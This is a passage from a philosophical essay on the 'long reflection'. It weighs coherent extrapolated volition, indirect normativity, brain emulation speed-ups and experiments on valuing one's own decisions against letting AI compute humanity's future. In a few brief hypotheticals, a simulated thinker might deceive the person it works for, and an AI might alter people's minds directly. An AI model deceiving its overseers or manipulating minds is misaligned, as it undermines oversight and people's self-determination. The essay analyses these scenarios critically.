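The AI then acts where the resulting wishes agree. It considers how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of people might block a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. Where it can't predict what people would choose, it leaves their options open. It can replace the procedure if people would prefer a different one. If it finds no agreement, it should fail visibly and do no harm. Yudkowsky considers adding a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

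Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind precisely. (He is an AI researcher, not the political philosopher Thomas Christiano.) "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way to find the right goal instead of the goal itself. In the definition in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the value of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) sets out Christiano's version in steps:

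1. The designers make a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. They specify an imaginary environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good.
3. The brain finally produces a utility function, U, which gives every possible world a score. The AI's goal is to bring about a world with a high score.

Nobody has to run this calculation in full. The post compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute exactly, but which a standard formula estimates with a tiny percentage error. The hope is that an AI could estimate U similarly, although nobody has a formula for what a philosopher would conclude after three centuries. Christiano called the proposal the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it was adequate.

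### The stage performance

The LessWrong user steven0461 used the same idea against the long reflection. During it, some authority has to keep out influences that would ruin humanity's thinking, such as a devastating war, and let in those that would improve it, such as a good argument. So it must be able to tell good influences on people's values from bad ones. An authority that can do that already knows most of what it would need to calculate where the good influences lead. It could take shortcuts to the answer and spare people the suffering and expense of living through the reflection.

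Suppose an AI runs this authority, and someone reasonably complains that it is unfair for them to have less influence just because they hate posting on Facebook. The AI could give quiet people's opinions more weight, but thousands of other reasonable complaints would follow. If the AI ignored them, people who enjoy posting on Facebook might determine the future of the galaxy. If it acted on all of them, the result would increasingly depend on its own view of how the debate should go, and the period would be "a stage performance of CEV with human actors", where CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition.

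Someone can protect a debate without being able to predict its result, just as a chess referee can stop players from cheating without being able to find the best move. Governments enforce rules against murder, bribery and censorship, which protect debate, without knowing who will win. These rules leave many distortions in place. Every parliament, for example, favours people who like speaking. The objection is therefore strong against a plan that demands a nearly perfect debate, but weaker against Ord's plan, which has no formal structure and takes place before anyone has a superintelligence to calculate the result.

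In the thought experiment, however, people already know how to build a safe superintelligence, so they could ask it for the answer. If it could predict what a century of argument would teach them to ask for, they could give it those instructions now. Reasons for waiting that depend on what people would learn, including MacAskill's, would then no longer apply, and the period's intrinsic value alone would have to justify the whole wait.

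### How detailed the calculation would have to be

To predict what people would conclude, an AI might have to reproduce their deliberation, including arguments that nobody has thought of yet. If it did this in enough detail, the simulated people might think and feel as real people do. They would then live through the two centuries inside the computer, including the wars, so the AI would not have avoided the period. With a less detailed simulation, nobody would suffer, but the prediction might be wrong.

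Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate what people would decide without creating conscious simulations of them, much as someone can imagine a friend's reaction without creating a second friend. He accepts that this may limit how well the AI can predict individuals, but thinks whole populations may be easier to predict. For instance, the AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposition. He also worries that avoiding conscious simulations could bias the results, for example by preventing the AI from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are conscious.

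Some predictions need very little detail. Nobody has to simulate a billion people to know that they would welcome a cure for malaria. Long chains of decisions are much harder to predict, because each decision depends on earlier ones. Suppose two centuries of self-government contain 20 turning points, and an AI has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each one correctly. If a mistake at any of them leads to a different final result, the AI has only a 36 per cent chance of predicting that result. With 99 per cent accuracy at each turning point, it has an 82 per cent chance. But if people would reach the same conclusions by many different routes, the AI could make several mistakes and still predict the final result correctly.

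There may also be no single outcome to predict. Yudkowsky notes that chance events at the quantum level would lead the same person to develop in different ways, so the AI would have to estimate a range of outcomes. It could do this by simulating the period many times. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain people, a thousand of them would contain roughly a thousand times as much war and bereavement as the period itself. Anyone who wanted to compute the outcome to avoid those harms would do far better to let people live through the period once.

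Christiano's version seems to need less computation because it models only one brain. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the designers' seemingly technical choices are ethical ones. For example, hunger makes people less generous and less clear-thinking, so the designers might leave it out of the model, but people's own capacity for hunger also helps them sympathise with others. The designers must also decide how long the brain should think, and the post doubts that anyone has useful intuitions about that.

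One brain may not be enough. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant argued that philosophical progress may be something whole civilisations achieve, because philosophers depend on other people for criticism and motivation. A thinker who woke up in an obviously artificial world would also know they were working for someone else, and might try to deceive that person. The participant therefore thought it might be safer to simulate an entire civilisation doing philosophy for its own purposes. That would mean simulating the billions of people whom Christiano's version avoids. Another participant replied that anyone who could recognise a civilisation good at philosophy could use the same criteria to build a good philosopher.

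### A civilisation inside the computer

Replying to steven0461, Vladimir Nesov was content for people to live through the reflection inside a computer. He imagined an AI that simulates our civilisation, working less like a physicist than like a novelist who starts without a plot and follows the characters. This takes far less computing power, and the AI can roughly predict how events will turn out long before they happen. It can use these forecasts to improve people's lives from the start, and it can summarise some episodes so that nobody has to live through them.

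Nesov thinks the people in the story would still make their own decisions, because their thoughts would determine what happened next. The AI's ability to predict those decisions would not change this, just as a woman who refuses a bribe makes that decision herself even if her husband knew she would. The people would also affect the outside world, because the AI would act on their eventual conclusions there, and Nesov guesses that this influence is a significant part of what would make them real. The result would be coherent extrapolated volition with real people in it, continuing the history of our civilisation.

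This is a good answer to the charge that the people would be actors, since nobody has written their lines. But using the forecasts to improve the story could prevent them from coming true. If the AI foresees that people will condemn boarding schools in 150 years and closes them in the fifth year, the people of the 150th year will have no experience of boarding schools and may never form the opinion that justified closing them. Yudkowsky's own proposal had a similar difficulty, because the AI's actions would change the future it was trying to predict. In 2004 he was still looking for a way to avoid an infinite recursion.

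Closing the schools early would also deprive people of the chance to win the reform by persuading their neighbours. If the AI only summarised a war, nobody would be hurt, but people in the next part of the story would remember fighting in it, and their pride in having made peace would rest on false memories. Without summaries or improvements, Nesov's proposal would simply be a period of human government that took place on a computer.

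### Progress that nobody understands

Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* offers a reason to distrust all these calculations. Dai thinks people are too flawed to build powerful AIs safely, to oversee them, or to serve as the model for their values. People have no workable moral theory, and they don't realise how bad they are at philosophy and long-term strategy. In practice, much of their morality is a competition for status, and flattery and plausible-sounding philosophy easily mislead them. Dai thinks these flaws are hard to fix even with AI assistance, partly because nobody understands what philosophy is well enough to know how to improve it.

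Even so, people have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long time. Dai would therefore preserve the environment in which that happened, and give nobody the power to derail the progress permanently. If a cheesemaker's cheese ripens well in an old cellar and she doesn't know why, she would be unwise to move it to a new cellar that copies only the features she thinks important. Designers of a simulation would face the same problem, because they would have to decide which features of human life to include. People who go on living keep all of those features, including whichever ones caused the progress.

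This is an instrumental argument against the shortcut. Dai wants to protect the process because it might one day make people fit to reshape the universe, and he allows that it might fail. If somebody discovered why morality improves and showed that a computer could reproduce the causes, Dai's argument would no longer be a reason to continue the process in real life. A superintelligence might well make that discovery. People would then have to decide whether its theory was right, using judgment that Dai considers poor, but an AI they knew to be honest could help them a great deal.

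Some of Dai's readers thought moral progress was less mysterious. One credited the gradual spread of ideas among people who have different blind spots and so correct one another's errors. Another credited technology, which has made slaves less useful to the rich and given public figures more reason to look kind. This second reader thought the improvement was almost entirely fake, since people who say they oppose cruelty to animals still pay for it. If the second reader is right, an AI might be able to model moral progress fairly easily, but people would have little reason to wait two centuries for more of it.

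Competition may have been another cause. In an earlier exchange with Paul Christiano, Dai suggested that good habits of reasoning spread largely because societies that had them conquered others, or because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. If so, a peaceful and secure long reflection would remove a condition for progress, just as a badly designed simulation might. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano put the loss at about a fifth, and saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck with bad ideas.

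### Whether reflection has one right answer

Commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* also disagreed about whether there is a right answer to find through reflection. One pointed out that the order in which someone studies world history, Western philosophy and Eastern philosophy could change what they finally believe, so slightly different versions of the same process might end in fierce disagreement. The commenter still thought a person could be wrong about their own values even after following the best process they knew.

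The commenter compared reflecting on values to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. After a hundred years of computing with the best method available, someone has found the factors 2 and 7 and concludes that what remains is prime, but they have missed another huge factor. A hypnotist then convinces them that the answer is 2 × 2. Reflection on values might likewise miss something crucial, or give way to an influence that only feels like new information.

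Another commenter replied that a number has the same prime factors whatever method is used to find them, but the values people reach may depend on the method. On a view in the tradition of David Hume, whatever people conclude from a process they endorse is what they value, and there is no further fact for the conclusion to match. This commenter did not yet know which process to endorse, and thought choosing one would partly be self-discovery. A third thought that people have no settled values about very unfamiliar situations and have to construct them as they go, often with several ways to do so. The first commenter partly agreed, saying that good reflection should lead people to reject slavery and avoid joining cults, but that it may not matter exactly how libertarian their conclusions are.

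If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, an AI could look for them without predicting what people would think. *For A Deep Reflection*, from Bentham's Bulldog's newsletter, suggests that AI-assisted reflection might eventually achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. A reader objected that any step of reasoning may contain an error, so a long argument becomes unreliable unless people test it against the world. Such tests could be slow. People would have to wait for children to grow up to see how they turn out under a new kind of school, unless an AI can predict that as well.

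On the Humean view, people's conclusions matter because they are people's own, but a good enough prediction of them would be enough. Replacing the process with a prediction is harder to justify if people construct their values by choosing among several acceptable ones, because an AI that picked one for them would be making the choice itself. Yudkowsky's AI would leave the choice open, so people would still have something to decide. They might not need two centuries to decide it, though, since the AI could describe the possibilities and hold a vote next month.

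### Wanting to bring the result about

Even if the AI's prediction is perfect, people might object to the shortcut if they want to bring about their future themselves as well as have it. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, distinguishes such wants with a series of imaginary machines. The experience machine gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Nozick thinks they would refuse to spend their lives there because they care about more than how life feels. They also care about what sort of people they are, so he adds a transformation machine that makes them whatever sort they like.

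Nozick's result machine produces any result in the world that its user would have produced, and adds the user's contribution to any joint activity. Nozick finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about these machines. He suggests that people may want to live their lives actively, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

Nozick was writing about individual lives, but an AI that carried out humanity's predicted decisions would be a result machine for a whole civilisation. Before an election, it could predict how everyone would vote after a long campaign and install the winner without a campaign or a vote. Citizens who cared only about who won should be satisfied. Anyone who would still want the campaign and the vote, knowing they would not change the result, values them for their own sake. Such a person could value two centuries of self-government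 in the same way, and even a perfect prediction of its outcome would not give them that.

Yudkowsky could answer that people do make the decisions under his proposal. He wrote on a mailing list that humanity's volition decides how the AI's own code should read, so it is not something external that the AI tries to satisfy. But someone can determine a decision without making it. If a husband orders dinner for his wife because he knows what she would choose, her tastes determine what she eats, but he makes the choice. Nozick wrote in 1989 that part of what people want is to really choose, not just to appear to.

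People are glad to have some result machines. Hardly anyone washes dishes in order to be the one who cleaned them, and many citizens probably feel the same way about drafting building regulations. They may feel differently about deciding how to raise their children or whether to go to war. The wish to bring things about oneself is therefore a better reason for people to keep certain decisions than to keep every decision for two centuries.

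Yudkowsky would also leave much of the work to people. He wants the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid", not decide its future, and he hopes that people will eventually be wise enough to govern by direct vote. He thinks the AI should not even show people its reasoning, partly because they should invent their own philosophies and partly for a practical reason. If people always asked the AI what they would conclude, it might one day reply "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition", because they would no longer be doing any thinking of their own for it to extrapolate.

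The shortcut would also give people results they weren't ready for. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage. He is certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. If an AI put the conclusions of 2226 into effect now, the people of 2026 would have to live under them without having heard the arguments. Like the subjects of Stilz's empire, they could not see the resulting institutions as their own work, even if their descendants would have built the same ones.

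The AI could spend years persuading people to accept the laws it had computed, which would bring back some of the delay. It could also alter their minds directly, but then it would be both Nozick's transformation machine, which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and his result machine, which produces whatever results they would have produced. Two centuries of self-government would produce citizens who understood their laws and had argued for them, and becoming such a citizen takes much longer than receiving the laws.

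## Whether running people at higher speed shortens the period

People could live through two centuries of self-government in about ten weeks as emulations, detailed computer models of their own brains, running at a thousand times normal speed. Nobody would have to predict how the period turned out, because people would live through every year of it. Nesov's simulated civilisation also put human government inside a computer, but his AI could skip parts of the civilisation's history.

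*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the same behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would reproduce the brain processes that hold the memory, so it could recall the event or report that it remembered nothing. A parliament of emulations might therefore still consist of people, rather than AIs as it would if its members were diary-trained imitations.

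The speed-up factor, k, is the number of years an emulated person lives through in one calendar year. A period of S subjective years takes S/k calendar years. If k is 1,000, MacAskill's ten thousand years of debate take ten calendar years, and his more ambitious million years still take a thousand.

### Everyone, some people or only researchers

If everyone becomes an emulation, the period lasts just as long for the people living through it, but the calendar delay falls a thousandfold, as does the amount of starlight that Bostrom counts as wasted in his impersonal calculation. Deaths from old age would stop, since emulations have no bodies to wear out. Even emulations run at ordinary speed would therefore have less reason to hurry, because they would already have much of the long life that superintelligence might bring.

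People would first have to accept being scanned, which destroys the brain in every method researchers now consider practical. Anyone who thinks the original person dies and a copy takes over would regard this plan as killing everybody to shorten the period. Emulations might also age mentally. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a world where emulations do most of the work, Hanson (2016) expects their minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, after which they would have to retire. If he is right, hardly anyone governing at the start of a thousand-year period would still be governing at the end.

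If only some people become emulations, everyone else gets one year's experience of governing themselves, while much faster people make nearly all the decisions. At a thousand times normal speed, a subjective year lasts slightly less than nine hours, so emulated politicians would live through most of a year while a voter slept for eight hours. A term of four subjective years would last 35 hours. Kolodny's complaint about subordination would apply here without any of the doubts that arise over AI, because the superiors would be human.

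The emulations would have a complaint too if everyone had an equal vote. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience a two-week referendum campaign among biological people as a 38-year wait. Giving people votes in proportion to their speed would shift power to the emulations, and eight million of them would then have as many votes as all eight billion biological people.

In the third case, emulated researchers build advanced AI earlier, so the period ends sooner for everyone and only the researchers live through the missing years. This can't happen in the pure thought experiment, where people already know how to build a safe superintelligence and choose to wait. It could happen if they were waiting because they didn't yet know how to build one.

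How much time the researchers would save depends on how much of their work is thinking. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* discusses a sealed room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes for every day outside. Such a room would be surprisingly little use to scientists, because they couldn't order a missing part or run a trial on patients until the door opened, and they would come out a year older. Emulations avoid most of these problems, since they don't age and can send messages or work on something else while they wait. But they are still subject to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one part of a job doesn't shorten the other parts. Suppose advanced AI needs another 50 years of work, nine tenths of it thinking and one tenth physical experiments. Researchers who think a thousand times faster would finish in just over five years, compared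 with 18 days if all the work were thinking.

Others have expected a far greater acceleration. In Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson describes their argument that replacing a thousand average researchers with a million emulations, each a hundred times as good and a million times as fast, would make progress a hundred billion times faster. Hanson replies that extra researchers bring diminishing returns. He also thinks that an emulated economy would grow largely by making more emulations, so it might double twenty times while innovation advanced ten steps. He calls this "a long age of em", but if the economy doubles in less than a month, as he expects, twenty doublings would take less than two calendar years.

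### Risks on two clocks

Some of the harm from waiting depends on calendar time. However fast anyone thinks, biological people age and farmed animals suffer at the same rate per calendar year, and an asteroid arrives on the same date. Other risks come from what people do, so they grow with subjective time. The table compares a thousand years of human government at ordinary speed with the same thousand years at k = 1,000. The two annual risks are invented for illustration.

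| Cost or risk | Clock | Ordinary speed | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight that nobody uses | Calendar | 1,000 years' worth | 1 year's worth |
| Natural disaster (one in a million each calendar year) | Calendar | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Ruinous war (one in 10,000 each subjective year) | Subjective | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Treaty that holds for 30 subjective years | Subjective | Lapses after 30 years | Lapses after 11 days |

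Speeding people up thus removes the losses that Bostrom counts but leaves most of the political dangers that Alexander lists. It only partly removes the danger of the secret AI project he worries about, because the project's researchers could also think faster, though its chip factories could not speed up. People outside the computer would also have less time to respond to trouble inside it. A diplomatic crisis that would ordinarily last a month would be over in about 45 minutes.

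A reply to Hanson on Econlib (2016) argues that even a small risk of conflict between emulations and biological people in each generation of emulations would add up, because many of their generations pass during one human generation. At k = 1,000, a 30-year generation takes eleven days. If the risk of conflict in each is one in a thousand, the risk over one biological generation is 63 per cent. According to the reply, the risk would also rise as emulations came to see themselves as a separate people. This danger is worst when fast and slow people share a world for decades. If the fast people live through a fixed thousand years and then hand over to AI, they pass through only about 33 generations.

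Emulations can also run slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's estimate that the slowest might run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. It observes that "immortality looks a lot like dying" at such speeds, because these people would jump straight to whatever came next. At a millionth of human speed, a thousand years would feel like less than nine hours, which someone who saw human government as only a delay might welcome. People who valued the period could live through it while others skipped it, but those who skipped it would have to trust the rest to keep the computers running.

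### A century of technology in ten years

AI could also compress history without speeding up people. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI systems doing research will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the years 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

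MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything accelerated equally, the same events would happen sooner. But human thought and conversation are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. They therefore offer a second version in which technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

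Under this kind of acceleration, people get ten years of deliberation to deal with a hundred years of new problems, so the decade doesn't contain a century of self-government. Someone who values the period because people settle their own affairs should prefer ordinary history, in which people can give proper thought to a larger share of those affairs. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the example to argue for preparing institutions now, and don't claim that the faster world would be worse overall.

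Emulating everyone would create the opposite imbalance, speeding up thought but not the physical world. Hanson expects travel across a city to seem very slow to typical emulations and space travel to lose nearly all its appeal. An emulated society could debate for a thousand subjective years during a year-long drug trial. That may suit philosophy, but it would not closely resemble the centuries in which people improved their morals. If technology caused much of that improvement, as one of Wei Dai's readers argued, the emulated centuries might bring less of it.

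### Hanson's age of em

Hanson gives the most detailed account of what fast emulations, or "ems", might do with their time. He assumes that firms can make and copy ems cheaply, then uses standard economics and other sciences to work out what follows. Ems would run at many speeds, typically around a thousand times human speed. They would take over most jobs, and their economy would double every few weeks. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that the whole era might last only a year or two, followed by something else, "I know not what". For ems at the typical speed, that would be one or two thousand years, comparable to the period Ord wants.

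By definition, this is human government if ems count as people, because they, not advanced AI, would make the decisions. It would still be very different from an extra thousand years of parliamentary government. Most ems would be copies of a few hundred highly productive people. They would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day for wages near subsistence, and many would exist for only a few hours to finish one task. Strong central rule would become easier to sustain, since a ruler could think faster than the subjects and fill trusted posts with copies of themselves. Hanson thinks "one em one vote" would work badly. He considers voting weighted by speed feasible, but it would need intrusive monitoring. Biological people would grow rich from their investments and live on the margins of em society.

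Hanson forecasts that competition would produce this, and he asks readers to try to see the em world as its residents would before rejecting it. Someone who wanted human government for its own sake could instead plan for one emulation of each citizen, no copying and the same constitution as before. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but says it would need strong surveillance.

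The citizens would also depend on whoever ran their computer. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* warns that the controller of a virtual environment could program it to return the whole community to an earlier state if, for example, a different party came to power. The same control could permanently protect human rights. Either way, the citizens would govern themselves only as far as the controller allowed, much like the subjects of a benevolent empire.

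### Which clock value follows

An emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human would experience a four-year prison sentence as four thousand years. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use a similar case, quoted in the forum thread *Sentience and clock speed*, to ask whether calendar time or subjective time matters morally. Most people would probably find such a sentence monstrous, which suggests that they care about subjective time. If subjective time also determines how much good things are worth, a thousand subjective years of self-government are worth as much in one calendar year as in a thousand.

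Whether value follows subjective or calendar time can decide whether the period is worth having. Suppose each year of human government is worth 1 unit and each calendar year of delay loses 2 units. At ordinary speed, a century of waiting gains 100 units and loses 200. At k = 1,000, a subjective century takes 0.1 calendar years, so it loses 0.2 units. Waiting is then worthwhile if value follows subjective time, because people gain 100 units. If value follows calendar time, they gain 0.1 units, and the loss is still twice the gain.

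In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that how long an experience feels doesn't matter in itself. He discusses pain rather than government. He grants that the opposite view is natural, since a person's welfare seems to depend on how things are from their own point of view, so a pain that feels longer should be worse. But merely believing that a pain lasted longer isn't enough to make it worse, just as someone who has six minutes of pain and thinks it was five is no better off. The experience itself would have to differ, and Mogensen asks what that difference could be.

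People sometimes feel time slow down in an emergency. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that a few seconds had seemed like five minutes. According to one theory, time feels slow in these cases because thoughts are moving unusually fast compared with events outside. Mogensen finds it hard to see why the relative speed of someone's thoughts should make a pain worse if its intensity stays the same.

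A second theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that more frames make time feel longer. Mogensen replies that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and counting frames gives absurd answers for it. If a whole stretch of continuous experience counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second. Perhaps unconscious gaps separate the frames of pain, so that a faster rate leaves less time without pain. But then the pain is worse because it occupies more clock time. The gaps also limit the effect. If each frame lasted 30 milliseconds and each gap 10, removing every gap would make the pain only a third worse, however fast the mind ran.

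Many people think a different example proves that a simulated life feels equally good at any speed. Engineers record everything that happens in Simone's brain during her life, and after her death they run exact simulations of it at different speeds. One finishes within an hour and another takes decades, but each simulated person has the same experiences in the same order and can't tell which run she is in. Mogensen answers that the experiences match only if we pair their moments by subjective time, which assumes the conclusion. If any pairing were allowed, one second of perfectly constant pain would match two seconds of it, but the two seconds are obviously worse.

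A defender of subjective time could distinguish these cases by counting mental activity. The slow simulation of Simone goes through the same steps as the fast one, while a mind that is in pain for twice as long at the same speed goes through twice as many. Mogensen doubts that there is a natural unit for comparing very different minds, though he allows that this may be less of a problem for human minds. He also objects that nobody has explained why the amount of activity should matter, but he presents this as a challenge and says he has no proof that it can't be met.

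Even if Mogensen is right about pain, his conclusion may not extend to self-government. He notes that the same question arises for other parts of a good life but doesn't try to answer it there. A pain is bad throughout the time it lasts, whereas the worth of an election seems to lie in the speeches, arguments and votes. A campaign with all of these would still be a campaign if fast people finished it in an afternoon. Knutzen's goal of understanding nature likewise depends on what people find out rather than how long they take. A defender who values what people do during the period can therefore accept that pleasures and pains should be measured in calendar time and still prefer the fast version, but one who thinks self-government simply makes each year of life more pleasant can't do both.

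### Whether emulation would arrive in time

Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons whose wiring scientists mapped in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. No method has recorded individual signals from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Mapping has gone faster. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

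In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, said that it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fruit fly neurons to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Some media channels took the demonstration for an uploaded fly, and Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* criticised the claims. Another response, *The digital sphinx*, asks whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body. According to a reviewer of the paper, its researchers trained their own model until it convincingly imitated natural behaviour. A lifelike walk is therefore weak evidence that a model works like a fly's brain.

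The closest attempt so far to simulate a human brain is a 2024 model from Fudan University with 86 billion simplified neurons, which ran on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of a brain's normal speed (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). At that rate, a thousand years of human government would take 120,000 years. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells.

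Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains. Such an emulation would have a human kind of mind but would not be a copy of any particular person, so it couldn't let existing people live through the period faster.

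Advanced AI will probably arrive before whole brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author worked with an AI model, forecasts human-level AI within five to ten years and emulation later. Even with a superintelligence's help, emulation would probably take at least another year, because neurons need months to mature in the lab and the chemical treatment of a brain takes weeks. Hanson had assumed that ems would arrive first, while other AI was less than halfway to human ability. If the memo is right, emulation can't shorten a period that ends when advanced AI arrives.

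Emulation could still arrive during a pause like the one in Plan A, in which expert AIs exist but people go on governing. The memo describes a worldwide halt to AI development as the best case for emulation, but also gives reasons to doubt the thousandfold speed-up. One emulation would need about 20,000 of today's leading AI chips, and every chip would have to exchange signals with the others after each tenth of a millisecond of brain time. The chips would have 20 microseconds for each step at five times human speed, but only one at a hundred times, which is about as long as a single message takes to cross the network. The memo therefore puts the practical limit at about five times human speed. Hanson, who assumes specialised hardware, expects cost to rise only in proportion to speed, up to about a million times human speed.

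At five times human speed, a thousand-year period would take two hundred years. Very few people could take part, since emulating eight billion people would need about 1.6 million times the number of chips forecast in the memo for the end of 2027. Most existing models also leave out learning, and an emulation that can't form memories can't follow a debate for more than a few minutes. According to the memo, long reflection is the hardest use of emulation to reproduce, speed up and check.

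The prospects are better if people have already decided to wait two centuries, because ordinary neuroscience might produce emulations during that time. If everyone became an emulation after 40 years, the remaining 160 would take about two months at k = 1,000, or 32 years at k = 5. People who wanted the full 200 years would then get them in just over 40 calendar years at k = 1,000, or in 72 at k = 5.

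## Experiments and surveys on whether people value deciding for themselves

Many defences of a human-governed period assume that people care about deciding for themselves, even when somebody else would decide just as well. Economists have tested this by measuring how much money people will give up to keep a decision, and pollsters have asked whether people would let machines decide. This evidence can show what people value, and sometimes whether a bias explains it, but it can't show that they are right to value it. In the 1950s nearly all Americans polled disapproved of marriage between black and white people, which was no evidence that such marriages were wrong.

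The evidence still matters to the arguments. The view that self-government is good because people care about it depends on people actually caring. If hardly anybody did, even those who think it is good regardless would have to explain why so few people cared.

### Paying to keep a decision

People usually have practical reasons for keeping control of a decision, such as expecting to decide better than others or doubting that others would make the effort. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, removed these reasons by having people play a game for money and later put a price on the choices they had made, without recognising the choices as their own.

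In the game, one player, the principal, can keep control of a risky project or give control to another player, the agent. Whoever has control decides how much effort to put in, and pays for it. More effort makes the project more likely to succeed. Before she knows what the agent intends, the principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over. If the agent would put in exactly that minimum, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

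*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) gives an example of how to measure the value a person places on control. If a principal keeps control, she puts in enough effort for a 50 per cent chance of success, which gives her an even chance of 195 points or 75. She would hand control to an agent who provided at least a 40 per cent chance of success. At that minimum, she has a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and otherwise gets 100. Later she sees these two gambles again among many others, without being told where they came from, and states the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of each. Suppose she says 140 points for the gamble from keeping control and 160 for the one from handing it over. She treated the two options as equally good during the game, so having control must have been worth 20 points to her.

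Bartling and colleagues' Swiss participants valued control at 27 points on average. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiment in France and Japan, participants valued it at between 19 and 42 points on average, depending on the country and the version of the game. These averages were 13 to 25 per cent of what the gambles were worth to the participants, and 89 per cent of principals placed some positive value on control.

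Ferreira and colleagues also tested why people put a premium on deciding for themselves. A principal might dislike being subject to another person's decision, enjoy having power over someone, or want to carry out her own decision. To separate these motives, they replaced the agent with a computer program in one version of the experiment, and in another had a program decide on behalf of a human agent who did nothing. Principals who faced only a program had no other person to be independent of or to dominate, yet their premium was still about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. The wish to carry out one's own decision was the only motive that clearly raised the premium. An earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with a different design, found that people wanted independence from others, so the question isn't settled.

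If the participants had mainly objected to having a superior, as Kolodny's argument would suggest, the premium should have shrunk when a program took over. They seem to have cared more about doing things themselves. But the program chose its effort at random and had power over only one small project. People might feel very differently about a program that was much cleverer than they were and governed them permanently.

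Freundt, Herz and Kopp used a more direct method in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). They adjusted the prize in one of two lotteries until a participant liked both equally. They then asked how much she would pay to pick between them herself instead of letting another person pick. Picking has no practical use when she likes both equally, so any payment must be for the choice itself.

On average, their 1,422 online participants would pay 5 per cent of the lottery's expected yield to choose for themselves. About 54 per cent of participants would pay to choose, offering an average of 14 per cent of the expected yield. Another 27 per cent would pay to have someone else choose, offering an average of 9 per cent, and the rest would pay nothing either way. The average premium for choosing halved when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, so some of these participants, unlike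 Ferreira's, seem to have minded another person deciding for them. It isn't obvious whether they would have seen an AI as more like the person or the coin.

The premium was also unrelated to participants' answers on standard psychological questionnaires about freedom and control. People who say they feel in control of their lives won't necessarily pay to keep control of a decision, which is a reason to interpret polls cautiously.

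In Bostrom's model, if a perfectly safe superintelligence would give people 60 more years of life, a year of human government has to be 1.5 times as good as a year without it to justify waiting. A premium of 5 per cent would make it 1.05 times as good, and even the highest premium in the French and Japanese experiments would make it only about 1.25 times as good. These premiums may understate the value of self-government, because people may care much more about who decides whether their country goes to war than about who picks their lottery ticket. They may also overstate it, because the participants had complete control over their decisions, whereas a voter shares each decision with millions of others. Somebody who would pay 5 per cent for sole control might pay almost nothing for a ten-millionth share of it.

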